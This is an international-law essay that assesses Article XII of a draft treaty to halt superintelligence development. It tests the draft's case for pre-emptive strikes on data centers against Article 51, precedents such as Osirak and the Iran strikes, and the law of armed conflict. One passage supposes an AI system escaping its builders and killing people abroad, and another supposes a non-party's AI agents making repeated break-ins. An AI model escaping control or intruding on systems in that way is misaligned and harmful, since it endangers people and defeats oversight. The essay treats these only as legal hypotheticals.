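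Article XII claims a right to act pre-emptively, but the action it describes is closer to prevention. Lawyers normally reserve "preemptive" for action against an imminent attack, as IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense* explains. Article XII calls superintelligence a threat to all parties but does not claim that developing it is an attack.

Article XII also omits two conditions of Article 51. Under that article, a state that acts in self-defense must report to the Security Council immediately, but Article XII lets a party delay its public statement for security reasons and does not require the party to send it to the Council. The draft also does not require a party to stop once the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security.

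### Four attacks on nuclear programs

The drafters cite several precedents for Protective Actions. One is Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998. It is a poor precedent for self-defense, because the two governments relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. The closest parallel on the drafters' list is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel had previously attacked nuclear reactors in two other countries.

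On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started. Israel claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs and that bombing it after it started would spread radiation over Baghdad. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. According to Just Security, the United States held at the time that a state's military capacity to harm another is not enough to justify defensive force. The General Assembly went further in November, voting 109 to 2 to call the raid an act of aggression.

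Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but it began a secret enrichment program that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Others think Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway and that the raid delayed him. On either view, the reactor's destruction may have pushed Iraq toward sites that were harder to find.

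Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, on September 6, 2007, but did not admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another. The project had depended on North Korean help, so Syria could not easily replace what it lost. Few governments protested the strike, but most said nothing about it, and Israel claimed no legal right to act. The case is therefore weak evidence that states consider such strikes lawful.

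American intelligence was sure that Al Kibar was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because analysts had found no plant for separating plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor partly for that reason. A coalition that found a Brazilian data center would face the same problem.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders for 12 days, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel invoked self-defense against what it called an existential and imminent threat, and the United States claimed to be defending Israel. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China, Russia and many Arab states condemned the attack. The head of the IAEA says any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, according to the text of his November 2026 report as published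 by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants. Before it, inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They have still not seen the plant and do not know where it is, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

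The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, with nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours that killed its Supreme Leader. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States justified the attack as defense of Israel, as part of an armed conflict that had supposedly continued since 2025, and as a response to an imminent threat, which it based on decades of Iranian conduct. An article in Just Security rejects all three grounds because the letter identified no Iranian attack on Israel before the strikes, the parties had agreed to a ceasefire in 2025, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. In another Just Security article, scholars who had given weight to imminence in 2025 found the new war harder to justify because the 2025 strikes had set Iran's program back.

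The war has not settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. A ceasefire began in April, and the United States declared it over in July after Iran attacked tankers. By mid-November Iran had not accepted new limits on its nuclear work, and inspectors could visit only its power station at Bushehr.

These cases suggest that bombing works best against a single site whose owner relies on foreign suppliers and cannot rebuild. A small non-party with one imported cluster and no way to get more chips would be in roughly that position, while a state with its own chip industry would be more like Iran.

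### The case for a strike, premise by premise

To justify bombing a training run in Brazil as self-defense, the drafters need five premises:

1. Superintelligence built anywhere threatens every state.
2. This site is building it.
3. Building it amounts to an armed attack or an imminent one.
4. Nothing less than force would stop it in time.
5. A strike would be proportionate and would work.

Someone who expects the builders to control their system will dispute the first premise. The drafters can answer that the system would be dangerous even then, because a government in control of a superintelligence could dominate every other government. But a threat to every state doesn't by itself justify force. Large nuclear arsenals also threaten every state, and in 1996 the ICJ did not treat their mere possession as unlawful.

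The second premise depends on evidence about the site. As with the duty to prevent harm abroad, a training run just above the cap would prove little. The evidence would be strong enough to support the premise for very few of the projects that Article XII might cover.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defense by the United States. They were discussing AI development in general, so a project close to superintelligence might be a stronger case for self-defense.

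Intent is the main difficulty in claiming self-defense. The drafters chiefly fear an accident, in which a company loses control of a system that it hoped would be useful. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the ICJ gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed its mines specifically at the United States. By that reasoning, a Brazilian company that wants to sell software is not attacking anyone. The drafters could cite the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations, in which most of the experts thought that only an operation's scale and effects matter. But those experts were discussing operations that a state had already launched, and a training run affects no other country while it is under way.

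The legal case for a strike would be stronger if an AI system escaped and began killing people abroad. Even if Brazil had not intended the harm, other states might argue that they could strike the data center because Brazil was unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria, and several allies agreed, though many governments reject it. Some lawyers also count a series of small attacks as one large attack. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) makes that argument about drone strikes and sabotage by Iran's allies. Repeated break-ins by a non-party's AI agents might also count as one large attack, but only if they caused serious harm.

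The drafters would answer that nobody may be left to respond after a superintelligence attacks. The rule against striking too early assumes that a victim can survive the first blow and then fight back. If it can't, the reason for waiting is much weaker. This is their best argument, and it explains why they rely on the idea of a last window of opportunity. In its paper on the 2026 war, the Jerusalem Institute of Justice argues that a threat becomes imminent when the technical window for preventing a catastrophe is about to close.

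Some governments accept part of this reasoning. In 2017 Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence that includes whether a state will have another opportunity to act. But that is only one factor, and the list was written to deal with attackers who were already planning violence. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that imminence requires clear evidence of an intention to strike as well as a narrow window in which to respond. The last-window argument shows a narrow window but not an intention to strike.

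Iran's case also shows how easily the claim of a last window to act can be repeated. Israel attacked in June 2025 on the ground that time was running out, and supporters of the 2026 war made the same argument eight months later. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because copies of a finished model could survive any strike. But each large training run could look like the last chance to act, and a coalition that accepted the argument once would have trouble explaining why it did not apply to the next run.

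The fourth premise, like a plea of necessity, fails whenever a peaceful alternative remains, and a two-month run would leave time for several. The drafters' best reply is that AI systems doing their own research could shorten the final stage to days. If the coalition had evidence that such research had started, waiting would be much harder to defend. Article XII's emergency exception does not require a party to explain why inspection was impossible.

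Proportionality, part of the fifth premise, is almost useless as a limit on strikes when the alternative is extinction. Suppose that the strike and the fighting after it would kill 10,000 people. Since about 8 billion people are alive, a simple comparison of expected deaths would favor the strike if the site had more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely. Limits on strikes therefore have to come mainly from the standard of evidence.

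A strike would achieve much more during training than after it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large storage drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them abroad in about nine minutes. A non-party that expected an attack would keep copies elsewhere. Destroying 100,000 chips halfway through a training run would still set the project back badly, because continuing from a copy would require similar hardware, which would be hard to get under the embargo. Once training was complete, the non-party could use a copy with far fewer chips, since running a model takes far fewer than training it.

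### Data centers as targets

The first real test of bombing commercial data centers came on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another drone struck near a third in Bahrain, damaging it. Fires broke out, and the water used to fight them did further damage. Banking and food-delivery apps failed. In April a second cluster of Amazon facilities in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline. Five months later Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

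The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most of Amazon's customers had moved their work elsewhere before its Bahrain data centers went offline. An AI company that expected an attack could move its models too. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that AI data centers tend to be much larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Emirati officials are now considering underground sites and drone defenses. If Gulf states stayed outside a halt treaty, such protections might make their newest clusters harder for the coalition to destroy.

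Under the law of armed conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Purpose" means future use. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test and finds that a center running military AI or processing intelligence would qualify as a target. A building does not become a target because its owner has a contract with an army, or because a model that an army now uses was once trained there. If the attacker is in doubt, it must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television reported that the attacks were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish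 that role before it attacks. The public record doesn't show whether any army was using the centers.

This test fits a halt treaty badly. If the danger is that a Brazilian company will lose control of its system, the data center contributes nothing to Brazil's military action. It would be a civilian object, and deliberately bombing it could be a war crime even if the United States had the right to use force against Brazil. The drafters might reply that the building has a military purpose because any government would put a superintelligence to military use, but that use would have to be close to certain, and the company's business plan would be evidence against it. The law would much more readily allow an attack on a data center where an army trained its own AI, although a commercial project could lose control of its system in the same way.

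Lawyers disagree about when data centers that serve both soldiers and civilians may be attacked. The United States and Israel treat such a building as one military objective, so they do not count the destruction of civilian servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and would forbid the attack if the harm was excessive compared with the military advantage. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that attacking data centers is generally prohibited, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers and the same building may support hospitals and water supplies. They think Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, and say those strikes may also have been unlawful.

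The disagreement matters less for a building that only trains one model. Few data centers are like that, and outsiders may not be able to tell which ones are. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) pointed out that even cloud providers may not know what their centers support. Attackers have to weigh the harm they can foresee, including deaths that result when a hospital loses its records.

Article XII of the MIRI draft does not incorporate the law of armed conflict. Its duty to reduce civilian harm "wherever practical" resembles the legal duty to take all feasible precautions, but it does not limit attacks to military objectives or forbid excessive civilian harm. Adding a sentence that makes every Protective Action subject to that law would fix the omission, but it would also prohibit bombing most commercial projects.

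An attack could also kill the people who work in the data center. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Article XII lists hardware, facilities and assets as targets and does not mention people. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in fighting, and writing code for a commercial model would not normally count. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, leaves open whether staff who run a center for an army's benefit might lose that protection.

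### What the parties' promise can do

In Article XII, parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as an act of aggression, but their agreement cannot change Brazil's rights. If the American strike was unlawful, Brazil could defend itself against it, and American forces would have no right to resist that defense, because nobody may claim self-defense against a state that is lawfully defending itself. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) applies this rule to Iran and finds that Iran's first strikes on American and Israeli forces were within Article 51.

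Brazil's right to defend itself would still have limits. Brazil could shoot down the bombers, but once the attack was clearly over, hitting an American base would be an armed reprisal, which international law forbids. Under Article XII, however, an action may continue until the target has given up or destroyed its chips. As long as Brazil kept any chips, it could reasonably expect more bombing, so its right to defend itself would continue.

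Iran went well beyond its right when it attacked gas plants, a hotel and data centers in Gulf states that had not attacked it. A smaller party to a halt treaty that hosted the bombers could also become a target, lawfully or not. It could share responsibility for the bombing too, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States in 2026 to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. If a party to the halt treaty closed its bases for the same reason, others might accuse it of impeding a reasonable measure, contrary to Article I.

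The promise also fails if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression. The 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory and accepts no political, economic or military justification. The Security Council can decide that an incident was not grave enough to be aggression, so a single strike that killed nobody might only be an illegal use of force. A campaign against several sites would be much more likely to count as aggression. Parties cannot avoid that result by agreeing to call the campaign something else, and the whole treaty could then be void under the Vienna Convention.

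Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, states must not recognize as lawful, or help maintain, a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. If the coalition seized Brazil's chips in such a breach and shared them among the parties, every party that accepted them would be breaking this duty, despite its promise under Article XII.

The promise could still have some lawful effects. Each party may give up its own right to impose sanctions on the attacker or to fight on the target's side. The United States and China could agree not to sponsor resolutions against each other's strikes. Each could also consent in advance, though only for itself, to Protective Actions on its territory, much as the African Union's members have agreed that the Union may intervene against genocide in a member state.

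The promise's political effect could be larger. In March 2026 the Security Council voted 13 to none to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbors and Jordan, without mentioning the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) argues that nobody can judge a use of force without considering the force that preceded it. Brazil could expect similar treatment from a Council whose two most powerful members had approved the strike. The Council's silence would not make the strike lawful, because a veto can block a resolution regardless of what the law requires.

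Article XII usefully requires states to stop once the threat has passed. The State Department's legal adviser took a looser view of the 2026 war, arguing that states need not keep reassessing necessity and proportionality during an ongoing armed conflict (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). If the United States joined the halt treaty and kept to that view, it would be accepting a stricter duty than it thinks the law imposes. Article XII also forbids using a strike as a pretext for regime change, a rule the opening attack of the 2026 war would have had difficulty meeting.

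### A non-party with nuclear weapons

In 1963 the United States considered a joint strike with its rival, the Soviet Union, on China's nuclear program. President John F. Kennedy had his envoy sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. The Johnson administration decided against attacking alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969 a Soviet official asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and the United States discouraged it. In both cases the great powers judged that attacking China was more dangerous than living with it as a new nuclear state.

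Yudkowsky and the MIRI drafters reject that judgment for superintelligence. Their reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the site would kill everyone, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent it, *q* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity the war would kill. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if *p* × *s* is greater than *q* × *f*.

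Suppose the strike has an even chance of working and a one in ten chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity. Then *q* × *f* is 0.05, and *p* must be above 10 percent. Many experts put the risk from all future AI development at 10 percent, so this one site would have to be as dangerous as they think the whole field is. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a lower threshold. The threshold is higher if the strike is more likely to start a war or less likely to work.

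Conventional strikes on nuclear-armed states do not always provoke nuclear retaliation. India hit Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers at their bases. But neither attacker was trying to take away something its enemy considered essential to survival, and a state that saw superintelligence as the key to its security might react differently. A 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use if an attack on the country's leadership or important strategic targets appears imminent. Governments would therefore be most likely to bomb the non-parties least able to retaliate, and a state that wanted to develop AI freely would have another reason to acquire nuclear weapons.

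### Illegal but justified

Some defenders of preventive strikes concede that the strikes are illegal. An independent commission similarly found NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal, because the Security Council had not authorized it, but legitimate, because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The Times of Israel describes people who judge the 2026 war on Iran in a similar way, as well as lawyers who see no legal basis for preventive war.

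The same view appears in the debate on halting AI. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that they knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory unless it has attacked first. The commenter thought Israel had been right to raid Osirak, but said the raid was no precedent because it was unlawful.

This position has an advantage over Article XII. A government that admits breaking the law leaves the rule intact for everyone else, and it can apologize, pay compensation and submit its evidence to judges. If it instead claims a legal right to prevent distant dangers, every other government gains the same right, and Russia or Pakistan could invoke it against a neighbor's laboratory. Khachatryan warns that the ban on force is losing its meaning as states stretch self-defense to cover whatever they think their grievances justify.

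Critics reply that governments seldom accept the consequences that would make the admission sincere. Israel paid Iraq nothing for Osirak, although the Security Council had found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The drafters would object for a different reason. They wrote Article XII partly so that states would know in advance what would happen to them if they pursued a superintelligence project. But the parties could deter such projects without claiming that an attack would be legal. They could warn that they might act in an extreme case, but any explicit threat of unlawful force would itself violate Article 2(4).
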